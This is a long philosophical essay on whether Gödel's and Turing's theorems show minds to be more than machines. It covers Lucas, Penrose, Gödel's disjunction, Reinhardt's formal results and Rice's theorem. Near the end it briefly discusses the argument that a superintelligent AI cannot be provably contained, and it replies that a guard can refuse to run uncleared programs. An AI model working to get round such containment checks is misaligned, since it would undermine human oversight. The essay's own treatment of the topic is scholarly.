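Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist first names a particular machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may then switch to a machine that has this sentence as an axiom, or to one that keeps adding such sentences by a rule, but Lucas can find a new Gödel sentence for that machine too.

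Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects and did not claim that minds are better. He called the question that machines cannot answer rather trivial. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that beating one machine in this way is not beating them all, and Lucas answered that he only had to beat the machine he was said to be. The mathematics that AI did in 2026 therefore doesn't refute him. A program could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still, on his argument, fail to match a mind because it could not prove its own Gödel sentence.

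An early objection was that people do more than deduce. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine must choose its axioms either at random, which would be a poor imitation of intelligence, or by rules, in which case Gödel's method applies to the rules. This reply overlooks that a machine that revises its answers can end up right about every halting question. No program can list all the answers such a machine settles on, so those answers are not the theorems of any formal system. We can still construct a sentence that amounts to "this machine never settles on accepting this sentence", but to see that it is true, we would have to know that the machine never settles on a mistake.

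Lucas also allowed that engineers might one day build something complicated enough to answer Gödel questions correctly. He would then have said that they had created a mind and not a machine, because nobody could explain the whole by the operation of its parts. A neural network on ordinary chips would still be a machine by this standard, because each step follows from the state of its parts or from a random choice among fixed options, even if the result is hard to predict.

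### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Step 4 is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent, and he may have no way of finding out.

The philosopher Peter Koellner shows how hard it can be to see that a system is consistent. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), he adds the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis were false, Peano arithmetic could disprove it, just as it could a false Goldbach conjecture, and the enlarged system would be inconsistent. So the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner was writing. The hypothesis was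 proved only in November 2026, after 167 years in which nobody had settled the question by looking at the axioms and seeing that they were consistent.

Lucas might say that an ideal mind could in principle see whether a system is consistent. Koellner answers that a mind able to tell whether *any* given system is consistent could also tell whether any given program runs forever, which no machine can do. Anyone who assumes that people have this ability has therefore already assumed Lucas's conclusion, that human minds can do something no machine can.

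In 1961 Lucas argued that people are entitled to regard themselves as consistent. He compared their contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. People give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it, he argued, and sane people are not prepared to assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent system proves everything. But this only shows that people try to be consistent. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians repaired it once they knew, but until then they had been relying on inconsistent principles.

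Lucas gives a more ingenious answer in *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003, a reprint of a 1968 article), where he argues that the mechanist has to supply the missing premise. Suppose a mechanist claims that Lucas is equivalent to a machine T. Lucas asks whether T can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, T is inconsistent, and Lucas says that he is not. If it can't, T must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. The Gödel sentence is then true, and Lucas can assert it while T can't prove it. Lucas concludes that he is not T in either case.

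Lucas thought that a mechanist who claimed to know T well enough to equate it with him should be able to say whether T is consistent. But someone could have good evidence from brain scans and behaviour that T matches Lucas without knowing everything that T can prove. And if the mechanist does tell Lucas that T is consistent, Lucas has received information from outside. T could also prove its Gödel sentence if someone gave it the same information as an extra axiom, so a fair comparison has to give the information to both or neither.

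### Being a machine without knowing which

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, accepts that Lucas has found a contradiction but questions what causes it. He argues that Gödel's theorems typically refute a combination of philosophical views, and that deciding which of them to drop takes further argument. Here the combination is roughly that some machine can prove everything I can, that I can identify this machine, and that I can establish its consistency. Lucas rejects the first. Benacerraf points out that one could instead reject the second and say that I am a Turing machine but don't know which one. Without the machine's program, I can't write down its Gödel sentence.

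Benacerraf also complained that Lucas used "prove" in two senses. Neither Lucas nor his imaginary machine, Maud, can prove the machine's Gödel sentence from its axioms. Lucas can argue for the sentence informally, but it isn't obvious that Maud couldn't do the same. Lucas had a good answer, which was that everything a machine does, including anything that looks like informal argument, follows from its program. We can therefore treat its whole output as the theorems of one larger system.

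Lucas's answer to the main objection was less successful. He thought that mechanism is empty if it never specifies the machine. But we can know that a sealed computer is running some program without knowing which one, and that claim is not empty. Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a subtler inconsistency, like claiming that some number has a property while granting, for each number in turn, that it does not. This would be a strong reply if Lucas could show, for each machine, that he isn't that machine. He can show this only for machines he knows to be consistent, and the one that matches him may not be among them.

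### Penrose's first argument

Penrose's conclusion was more careful than Lucas's. He argued that mathematicians don't find out mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Replying to nine commentators on *Shadows of the Mind* in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) noted that none of them had disputed this. A mechanist can accept it too, by holding that mathematicians use an algorithm that nobody can know to be sound.

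So Penrose tried to show that an unknowable algorithm is implausible. Each step of a mathematical proof must come down to something people can see to be right. If a system F captured our reasoning, Penrose argued, we would see that its axioms were true, and we couldn't find its rules fundamentally dubious. We would therefore know that F was sound.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that F need not look like the systems in logic textbooks. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers "yes" or "no". An equivalent set of axioms and rules always exists, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain, and we have no reason to think that anyone could check them.

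The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports David Chalmers on this point. Lean could check every step, but nobody can tell from Claude's parameters whether Claude's reasoning is sound. A proof can therefore have transparent steps even when an opaque process found it.

Penrose considered an unknowable algorithm far-fetched but did not rule it out. It would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the reach of standard set theory, and such problems played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability was not computational, which led him to look for uncomputable physics in the brain. But a mechanist can accept that natural selection favoured a general ability without accepting that it is not computational. If a general ability to reason helped our ancestors to survive, advanced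 mathematics could be a by-product of it, whether or not a computer could have the same ability.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had seen the gap in this argument ten years before Lucas's paper. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture he drew a weaker conclusion, which he considered a mathematically established fact. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle, or both are true.

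Koellner sets out the reasoning using three sets of statements. T contains the true statements. K contains the statements that an idealised human mind could prove with unlimited time and no mistakes. F contains the theorems of some formal system, or equivalently the output of some machine.

1. If F contains only truths, it doesn't contain all of them, because it is missing the statement that F is consistent.
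2. If people could prove that F contains only truths, they could also prove that F is consistent. So K would contain something that F does not.
3. If people can't prove that about F, step 2 tells us nothing, and K might be exactly the same as F.
4. Suppose that it is. Everything in K is true, so everything in F is true, and by step 1 there is some truth that F is missing. K is missing it too. People can't disprove it either, because it is true. So no human proof can settle it.

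A stronger system can settle the usual examples of incompleteness, but a problem of the kind in step 4 would remain unsettled in every system that people could ever recognise as correct. Gödel said that such problems would include questions about equations in whole numbers.

Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He also believed that both halves of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, its workings can't reduce to those of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics can't be merely a human creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. That last premise is doubtful, because people invented the rules of chess without learning whether White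 can always force a win.

The disjunction is about an extremely idealised mind. K contains every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner accepts this idealisation for the sake of argument but is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Benacerraf had pointed out that any actual person's output is finite, and a simple program can print any finite list of theorems. So even if the first half of the disjunction is true, it doesn't follow that any living mathematician will ever prove something that a computer can't.

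### What a knower can know about itself

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt expressed these questions mathematically. The version that Koellner uses, called EAT, combines the axioms of arithmetic with rules about truth and about what an ideal knower can prove. The knower can prove every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what it can prove. Whatever it can prove is true, and when it can prove something, it can also prove that it can. These assumptions are generous about human ability, so it is more significant if mechanism is consistent with them.

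Formal systems can be numbered, and F_e is the system with number e. K is the set of statements the knower can prove, and K before a statement means that the knower can prove it. Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism.

| Version | In symbols | Is it compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine's output is exactly what the knower can prove | ∃e (K = F_e) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The knower can prove that some machine's output matches | K ∃e (K = F_e) | Yes (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
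| There is a particular machine whose output the knower can prove to match | ∃e K (K = F_e) | No (Reinhardt) |

The third version fails for the reason Gödel gave. Suppose the knower can prove that it has the same output as machine 12. It can also prove that everything it proves is true, and therefore that machine 12 is consistent. Machine 12 can't prove this, so the two outputs differ, which contradicts the assumption.

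The second and third versions differ only in the order of two symbols, but they mean different things, just as knowing that some raffle ticket will win is different from knowing which one will. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism may have had a good argument against the third version and mistaken it for an argument against the first.

Reinhardt's and Carlson's results show that mechanism is compatible with EAT, so nobody can refute mechanism from EAT's assumptions alone. They don't show that the mind is a machine. As far as Koellner can tell, EAT covers every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose made explicitly. To refute mechanism, someone would have to add a new assumption about truth or human knowledge, as Penrose does in his second argument.

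### "Suppose I am F"

The second argument appears late in the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, and most of the book's first critics missed it. It does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In this argument, "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof available to people".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that my methods of proof are sound. On this supposition, then, F is sound. So is the larger system E, which consists of F with "I am F" added as an axiom, because adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
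3. So, on the same supposition, the Gödel sentence of E is true, and E cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly the resources that E has.
5. So E can prove its Gödel sentence after all, which is a contradiction. I am therefore not F, and the same goes for any other system.

Chalmers thought this argument far better than the earlier ones and found no knockdown refutation. His version starts from the supposition that I *know* I am F. That version would still rule out our discovering by experiment which program we are. Penrose answered that he needed to suppose only that I am F, which leads to the stronger conclusion that we are not any system we could come to know.

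Chalmers located the problem with the argument in step 2. At Daryl McCullough's suggestion, he adapted a theorem of the logician Martin Löb to show that unshakeable confidence in one's own consistency leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose someone can do arithmetic, believes whatever follows from their beliefs, and knows that they do. Whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it, and they know this too. They are also certain that they never believe a contradiction. Gödel's method gives a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". They can now reason as follows.

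1. If I believed S, I would believe that I don't believe it, because that is what S amounts to. I would also believe that I do believe it. So I would believe a contradiction.
2. I never believe a contradiction, so I don't believe S.
3. But that is what S amounts to, so S is true.
4. I have now concluded that S is true, so I believe it. By step 1, I believe a contradiction.

This argument does not depend on whether the person is a machine. So when Penrose reaches a contradiction and blames the supposition "I am F", he may be blaming the wrong premise. Chalmers would instead give up the claim that we can know for certain that we are sound, even if we are.

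Penrose replied that Chalmers had proved too much, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. He proposed limiting the statements about which the reasoner claims to be reliable. Imagine a reasoner that asserts every true statement of the form "this program never halts", and nothing else. It can privately trust itself completely without contradiction, because S is not of that form and the reasoner never has to assert it. No program could be such a reasoner, but Penrose only needed to show that trusting oneself can be consistent.

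The example does show that, but the restriction causes a new problem. "I am F" isn't a statement about a program never halting either, but E has it as an axiom and must reason from it. If F can handle only the permitted statements, adding "I am F" gives it nothing it can use. If F can reason more widely, about its own truth and reliability, the contradiction may return. In 2003 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argued that the usual ways of restricting truth and knowability either break Penrose's reasoning or need assumptions a mechanist can reject.

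Making the argument precise requires a theory of truth that covers statements which themselves mention truth. Such theories are hard to construct because of sentences like "this sentence is not true". Gödel had hoped that solving these paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this idea with a system called DTK. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. Koellner found that this remains so under stronger assumptions about what people can prove, and he saw reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

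Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018), found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He did construct a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he judged the result implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of that theory. Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan, in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), defend two steps that Koellner rejects. In these steps, Penrose moves from having proved a formula to saying that it is true, or that people can prove it. Koellner objects that DTK gives the formulas in question no definite truth value. Corradini and Galvan argue that we can read the formulas as being about arithmetic, which makes both steps legitimate, but they conclude that the argument remains partly inconclusive.

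### What is left of the argument

In 2022 Penrose still denied that a computer could be conscious, while Chalmers thought that one could, according to *Chalmers and Penrose Clash Over "Conscious Computers"* in Mind Matters, an outlet sympathetic to Penrose's view. Much of the current interest in Penrose's position concerns consciousness more than mathematics. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Campero, Shiller and colleagues list 14 objections to digital consciousness, including that consciousness requires some uncomputable ability. They take no side, and they disagree with one another about the objections.

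A machine can now also do what Lucas thought set minds apart, at least for systems other than itself. Claude's proofs for the record Turing machines of October 2026 apply to set theory the same kind of reasoning that Lucas used against machines. This doesn't refute Lucas, who would ask about the Gödel sentence for Claude itself, not for set theory. But nobody can write that sentence and see that it is true, because they would have to write down everything Claude could ever assert and know that it was consistent, and Claude makes mistakes.

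Gödel's disjunction still holds. So does his conditional claim that if people can prove that a machine's mathematics is sound, the machine can't prove everything that people can, because it can't prove its own consistency. Reinhardt also proved that if people could show, for each statement, that the machine proves it if they can prove it, then they could also show that they will never prove the machine consistent.

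For AI, this means that people could never prove that a program was sound if it could prove everything an ideal human mathematician could. They might still have good reason to trust it, for example if it had worked for decades without a known error. In conversations that Hao Wang recorded, Gödel accepted that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition, though he thought it highly unlikely. In that case, he said, either we would not know exactly how the computer was specified or we would not know that it worked correctly.

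## The reply that humans face the same limits

Turing answered the argument from logic eleven years before Lucas published his version. In the paper that proposed testing machines by conversation, Turing (1950) discusses the Mathematical Objection, which says that logicians have proved every digital computer must fail on some questions, while the human intellect supposedly has no such weakness. Gödel's theorem was the best-known result of this kind, but Turing preferred to use his own because it is directly about machines, whereas using Gödel's requires first describing machines as logical systems.

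### A question that defeats one machine

Turing's question to M, the machine under examination, has the form "Will the following machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", followed by a description of some machine. He doesn't spell out the description that defeats M, but a description of a machine D that works as follows would do so.

1. Whatever anyone asks it, D first runs M on the question "Will D ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" (A program can contain a full description of itself, so this is possible.)
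2. If M's answer is "No", D answers "Yes".
3. If M's answer is "Yes", D answers "No". If M never answers, neither does D.

M is wrong whichever answer it gives, and can avoid error only by never answering. Someone who has followed the reasoning and sees M give a definite answer knows that the answer is wrong. Turing grants that this produces "a certain feeling of superiority", which he thinks is genuine. The onlooker has much less reason to feel superior if M stays silent. The right answer is then "No", but to be sure of that, the onlooker would have to know that M will never answer, which is another question of the same kind.

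Turing replies that the limits of any particular machine are proved, while people have merely asserted that the human intellect has none. He adds that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who catches a machine in an error has beaten only that one machine. Another machine can copy M except when asked about D, in which case it runs M and reverses the answer. The new machine is right about D whenever M gives an answer. It will fail on its own version of D, but a third machine can get that one right. Turing concludes that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer than those people.

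In a 1990 retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas explained why he hadn't used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove. He wrote that Turing's theorem shows what a computer can't do, but that it isn't so obvious that a mind could do it. He used Gödel's theorem because it also shows that the unprovable sentence is true. But that holds only if the machine is consistent, and this can be as hard for Lucas to tell as it is for the onlooker to tell whether M will ever answer.

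### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had made a bolder remark in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (date and quotation from Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was discussing machines that try to tell the provable formulas of a logical system from the unprovable ones. For certain systems no machine can do this every time, so a machine that never errs must sometimes give no answer. A critic might say that a mathematician, by contrast, would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision.

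Turing thought the comparison unfair. A machine that was stuck could also guess, and would sometimes be wrong, as mathematicians are when they try new methods. People overlook a mathematician's blunders and allow another attempt, but would probably not do the same for a machine. He added that we can't infer from the theorems how intelligent a machine might be if it doesn't claim to be infallible. The human advantage in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem also depends on the AI being infallible, since they define an accurate AI as one that never makes a false claim.

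Taken literally, the remark is too strong. An AI that publishes only what Lean has accepted makes no logical errors in what it publishes, unless Lean itself has a fault. The AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 worked roughly like this, with a fallible model suggesting steps and a reliable checker rejecting the bad ones. A machine can't both be infallible and answer every question. But mathematicians often leave questions unanswered, and doing so seems compatible with intelligence.

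### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

A year after Lucas's paper appeared, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley constructed a sentence for Lucas like the one Lucas constructs for a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives this version of the sentence, here called W: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula".

1. Suppose that Lucas asserts W. He is then committed to the view that he can't assert W and remain consistent.
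2. But Lucas also maintains that he is consistent, as his argument against machines requires. Having asserted W, he is committed to a contradiction.
3. So he can't consistently assert W. That is exactly what W amounts to, so W is true.
4. If Lucas stays consistent, there is a truth that he can't assert, although anyone else can.

A machine is in the same position with its Gödel sentence. If the machine is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, but an outsider may be able to.

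Whiteley can consistently assert W, and so can a chatbot. Lucas held that one such sentence is enough to show a difference. By that standard, the chatbot has shown that it differs from Lucas, and Lucas could show that he differs from Whiteley by asserting "Whiteley cannot consistently assert this sentence". These conclusions are true, but they have nothing to do with who has a mind, because anyone except the person named in such a sentence can consistently assert it.

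The parallel isn't perfect, because a Gödel sentence is about whole numbers, while W is about a particular man and what he says. To turn W into arithmetic, we would need a program that lists everything Lucas could ever assert, and whether such a program exists is what's in dispute. So W doesn't show that any truth about numbers is beyond him. Lucas could also believe W without saying it. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1981 that we wouldn't even believe such a sentence about ourselves, but *The Mind's I Has Two Eyes* (Martin and Engleman, 1990) defended Lucas on this point.

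In *Minds, Machines and Godel*, a reply with the same main title as Lucas's paper, Whiteley (1962) wrote that he objected to Lucas because he didn't believe that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle whether people are machines. He wasn't trying to prove that they are, and his sentence supports his more modest position well.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a related puzzle about knowledge against Lucas in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. It concerns a sentence that amounts to "Anna doesn't know this sentence". If Anna knew it, it would be true, because people can't know falsehoods, and so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. But Anna can follow this proof, and she knows its premises, so she ought to know the conclusion. The puzzle doesn't assume that Anna is a machine or that a program could list what she knows, so a mind that surpassed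 every machine would face it too.

Schwarz thinks the puzzle shows that our concepts of knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, not that Anna has a weakness. So he thinks no serious philosophical argument should rest on them, and Lucas's rests on very similar assumptions. Schwarz also argued that people who are aware of what they believe can't consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, which is close to what Chalmers argued against Penrose. In April 2026, he conceded a gap in this second argument after a reader pointed out that "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" isn't itself a mathematical statement, but the puzzle about knowledge doesn't have that gap.

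### How much the reply claims

When people reply that humans face the same limits, they may mean any of three things, which need different amounts of evidence.

**Nobody has shown that humans are exempt.** Turing gave this short answer, and it is enough to block the step from the theorems to human superiority, though humans could still be exempt. Hofstadter argued that they are not, but he could not prove it. A mechanist can keep adding Gödel sentences to a machine, and then a rule that adds them all at once, without ever reaching the end. Mathematicians number these stages with infinite numbers called ordinals, and Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can name every ordinal the process might need. Hofstadter inferred that a human mind would run out of names too.

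Lucas replied in his retrospect that this assumes what it was supposed to prove, and he was right. He also said that only the mechanist needs the names, since the mind just has to take the next step, which is always easy. This is less convincing, because the next step is safe only if the mechanist's latest machine is still sound, and no program can determine in general which descriptions of stages are legitimate. Lucas would have to show that people can. Turing had written in the 1930s that recognising legitimate descriptions takes intuition, so neither side can use this to win the argument.

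**The limits do apply to humans.** One argument for this is that a program could print everything a person says in a lifetime. Lucas replied, "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me". For him, the question is whether a program can match everything a living person *could* go on to do. This seems fair, because a list compiled afterwards doesn't explain how the person came up with what they said.

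The better argument comes from physics. Brains are made of ordinary matter, and as far as anyone has been able to test, a computer with enough time and memory can simulate the known laws governing ordinary matter as accurately as we like. If that is true of everything that matters in the brain, a program could reproduce what a person might say, apart from chance events. Chance wouldn't let brains solve problems that computers can't, because if a coin-tossing machine can reliably solve a problem, an ordinary machine can solve it too by working through the possible tosses. Physics also limits how much information a brain can hold. Penrose, however, thinks the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. Nobody has found such physics or proved that it doesn't exist.

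Human error is another kind of evidence for this reply. People, like language models, sometimes contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But to outdo every machine, a person would have to be right about every machine, and people have not come close to that. Even Gödel's notebooks contain false theorems, and nobody has yet determined whether each six-state Turing machine halts.

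Olszewski (2024), in *The Limits of Computer Science. Weizsäcker's Argument*, disputes that humans share these limits. He argues that if the Church–Turing thesis is true, the theorems apply to people. If we assume only that AI works like a Turing machine, they apply only to AI, and humans may be able to solve the halting problem. His other example is the omega-rule, a rule of inference that lets you conclude that every whole number has a property once you have proved it for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever. Adding this rule to the usual axioms of arithmetic yields every truth about whole numbers. Olszewski thinks that people can use the rule and that machines apparently can't.

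But anyone can *state* the omega-rule in one line, and a machine can print that line. Using it in full would mean finishing infinitely many proofs, which no person has ever done. People can prove infinitely many cases with one general argument, but a formal system can do that too. Olszewski admits that his examples are not fully conclusive. He also relies too heavily on the Church–Turing thesis, which doesn't rule out a human insight that follows no instructions. Ruling that out requires the claim about the brain.

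The reply should specify which limits humans share. Krajewski (2020) rejects Lucas's and Penrose's arguments but accepts two consequences for people: we can't prove that we are consistent, and we can't fully describe our notion of a whole number. People can still do mathematics despite both limits.

**AI can match or surpass people while being subject to all of these theorems, whether or not humans are exempt.** Suppose Lucas was right that people can always see the truth of a sentence that a given machine can't prove. The machine could still be better than people at science, at running a company and at proving every theorem anyone had ever wanted to prove. Lucas said as much himself. This is the most useful version of the reply for anyone wondering what AI will be able to do, but it shows only that the theorems don't rule out such an AI, not that a particular AI will succeed.

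### Different abilities under the same limit

Humans and machines can have the same limits without being about equally able. Gödel's theorem applies to both Peano arithmetic and ZFC, but ZFC is stronger in arithmetic. It proves everything about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic does, and also Goodstein's theorem, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

Speed can matter as much as the choice of axioms. Neither a person nor a laptop can calculate the busy beaver function for every size of machine. But a person following the record-holding five-state Turing machine at one step per second, without sleeping, would take about 18 months to see it stop, while a laptop takes well under a second. Turing criticised philosophers and mathematicians for overlooking this sort of difference, because they tend to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too, and so see no value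 in working them out. Much of what people pay experts for is working out consequences.

Memory matters too. Turing answered the complaint that machines behave in too few different ways by saying it was really a complaint about how little they could store. Until shortly before he wrote, storing even a thousand digits was very rare. Theorems about what is possible with unlimited time and memory don't capture any of these differences.

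### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is much more optimistic about human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, no AI or alien could surpass us the way we surpass chimpanzees, because we could in principle understand anything it could.

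The idea resembles universality in computing. Once a machine is flexible enough to run any program, no ordinary computer can compute anything that it can't. Turing wrote in 1950 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, was universal, so it could have imitated any other digital machine if it had enough storage and speed. Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain things has a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it.

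Deutsch defends this view by posing a dilemma for anyone who says that an AI might understand something no human ever could. If the obstacle is that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can use computers to help, as they have long used pencil and paper. If the obstacle is something else, the claim is that part of the world is inexplicable to us however much help we get. He regards this as little better than an appeal to the supernatural, because one could say it about anything and nothing could count against it.

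This is a good argument against vague claims that some minds are beyond our comprehension, but it assumes, without showing, that what holds for computing also holds for explaining. Someone could carry out every step of an AI's program by hand, write down the finished proof and have no idea why the proof works. (If producing one word takes a trillion arithmetic operations, a person doing one per second would need about 32,000 years for each word.) Deutsch's conclusion also requires that every explanation can be broken into pieces that a human can grasp and put back together.

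The mathematics of 2026 gives some evidence on both sides. Dana Moshkovitz found the AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture almost impossible to read without AI help, which suggests that such help makes a difference, as Deutsch would expect. But reading the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis at ten seconds a line would take more than 20 years of full-time work. This shows that something a person can do in principle may take a working lifetime, but not that the result is beyond human understanding, because a formal proof is usually far longer than the explanation a mathematician would want.

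Deutsch's claim also depends on physics. Logicians have defined machines more powerful than any ordinary Turing machine, such as one that can consult an infallible halting detector, and these definitions are mathematically consistent. If physics allowed us to build such a machine, there would be a higher kind of computer, and perhaps a higher kind of mind. Nobody knows how to build one, and most physicists think it is probably impossible.

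Even if Deutsch is right, a mind of the same kind as ours that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. Deutsch replies that people could use the same hardware, but universality doesn't settle the practical questions of whether they would get it in time and whether they or the hardware would then be doing the thinking. So his claim gives no reason to expect people to keep up with AI.

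### "Humans are also finite"

The shared-limits reply also raises a problem for people who think incompleteness matters for AI, because they have to explain why a limit that applies to everyone is worth bringing up. *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a September 2026 draft paper by the independent researcher Fabio Buono, takes up this objection.

Buono considers what he calls finite syntactic systems, which have finite lists of symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. He argues that if such a system is consistent and expressive enough, there is at least one theorem about its own limits that it can't produce. To apply this to a language model, he fixes the model's parameters and has it always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Each text that fits in the model's memory then gives one rule, which adds a particular token to that text.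 The list of rules is finite, but with 100,000 tokens to choose from and texts of 1,000 tokens, it would have about 10^5000 entries.

Buono admits that a language model may contradict itself across different prompts, so he applies the theorem to one run at a time. He also admits that a model alone may not be expressive enough. His main case is therefore a model combined with a proof checker such as Lean, which supplies the logic.

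He accepts the objection that humans are also finite as essentially correct, and says he isn't trying to show that language models are worse off than people. In his view the theorem still matters because the limit doesn't depend on a model's design or size, and adding a checker doesn't remove it. Anyone using such a system for security ought to know that some statements will defeat it.

That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves little that is specific to AI. When a model works in Lean, it can't prove statements that Lean's logic can't prove, and neither can a person using Lean. The security risk also depends on what the checker is for. If it runs only programs it can prove safe, it will reject a safe program whose safety it can't prove, which is annoying but not dangerous.

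Some of Buono's stronger claims are wrong. Contrary to what he writes, a system that keeps its old theorems as it learns new ones doesn't acquire new blind spots, because anything it can't prove afterwards it couldn't prove before either. He also says that a finite system can understand the theorem about its limits if somebody communicates it from outside, but can't originate it. On Buono's own view, though, Gödel was a finite system, and he originated the general theorem. A formal system with enough arithmetic can also prove that if it is consistent, there is a sentence it can't prove.

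Buono also wrongly says in the groundwork that a program can decide whether a statement is derivable because it can list all the derivations. Listing them will eventually confirm any derivable statement, but it may never rule out a statement that isn't derivable. Gödel's theorem doesn't need this step, so it still applies to Lean. It doesn't apply to the enormous table of rules for the model alone, because a table that produces finitely many texts can't contain all the arithmetic that the theorem requires.

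## What a program cannot verify about programs, including itself

People want to know more about a program than whether it ever stops. A bank wants to know whether its software ever pays the same bill twice, and a phone company wants to know whether an app ever sends a user's contacts to a stranger. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result on halting to almost all such questions about what a program does.

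### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly tell which is which in every case. A program's behaviour here means the output it gives for each input, including no output if it never stops. Whether its text contains the word "while" is not part of its behaviour, because a programmer could rewrite it without that word and get the same outputs. The theorem also excludes properties that every program has, since a detector for those could answer "yes" every time.

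The proof works the same way for any behaviour. Suppose a detector can always tell whether a program adds correctly, meaning that the program prints the right total for any two whole numbers.

1. Take one program that adds correctly and another that always prints 0.
2. Write a program r that begins by running the detector on r itself.
3. If the detector's answer is "adds correctly", r goes on to print 0. If the answer is "doesn't add correctly", r goes on to add correctly.
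4. Either way, the detector is wrong about r.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument to conclude that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligent AI, because no program can tell for every program whether running it would harm people. But a guard doesn't have to classify every program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a guard that refuses to run any program it hasn't cleared as safe.

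### Proving one program correct

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The C code runs to about 8,700 lines. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines and was checked by a program called Isabelle. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof rules out entire kinds of faults, such as crashing or looping forever while handling a request.

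The seL4 proof succeeded in large part because the team designed the system with the proof in mind, avoiding features of C that are hard to reason about. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, and it would not catch a mistake in the specification.

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions that should behave like the original. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. The C compiler CompCert doesn't have to, because Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that each step of its translation preserves the program's behaviour. Their proof covers every C program whose behaviour the C standard defines. CompCert may fail to translate such a program, but if it finishes without reporting an error, the proof guarantees that the translation behaves like the original.

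Programmers use cautious checkers like this every day. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code unless it can confirm that the code is free of certain memory errors. Some of the programs it rejects don't have these errors, and programmers rewrite them so that they compile.

An AI can work in all of these ways. It can also supply a program along with a proof of some fact about it, and a proof checker can confirm that fact without anyone having to trust the AI.

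### An accurate system that must answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem does not rule out a detector that may answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan studied what such a detector must miss, in a paper posted in 2025 and published at the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing. Their theorem concerns three properties, which they define as follows.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. For each problem it either answers correctly or abstains.
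- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

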